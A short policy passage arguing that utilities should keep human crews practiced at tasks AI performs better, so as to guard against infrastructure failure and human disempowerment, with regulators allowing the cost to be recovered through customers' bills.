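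Keeping people in practice at work that AI does better would help protect against both infrastructure failure and human disempowerment. Utilities would have crews who can restore power by hand, and those crews would keep some of the leverage that comes from being needed. This practice will look more wasteful as the AI improves, so managers will be tempted to cut it first. Regulators could let utilities recover the cost through customers' bills, as many regulators already do for spare power stations that rarely run.
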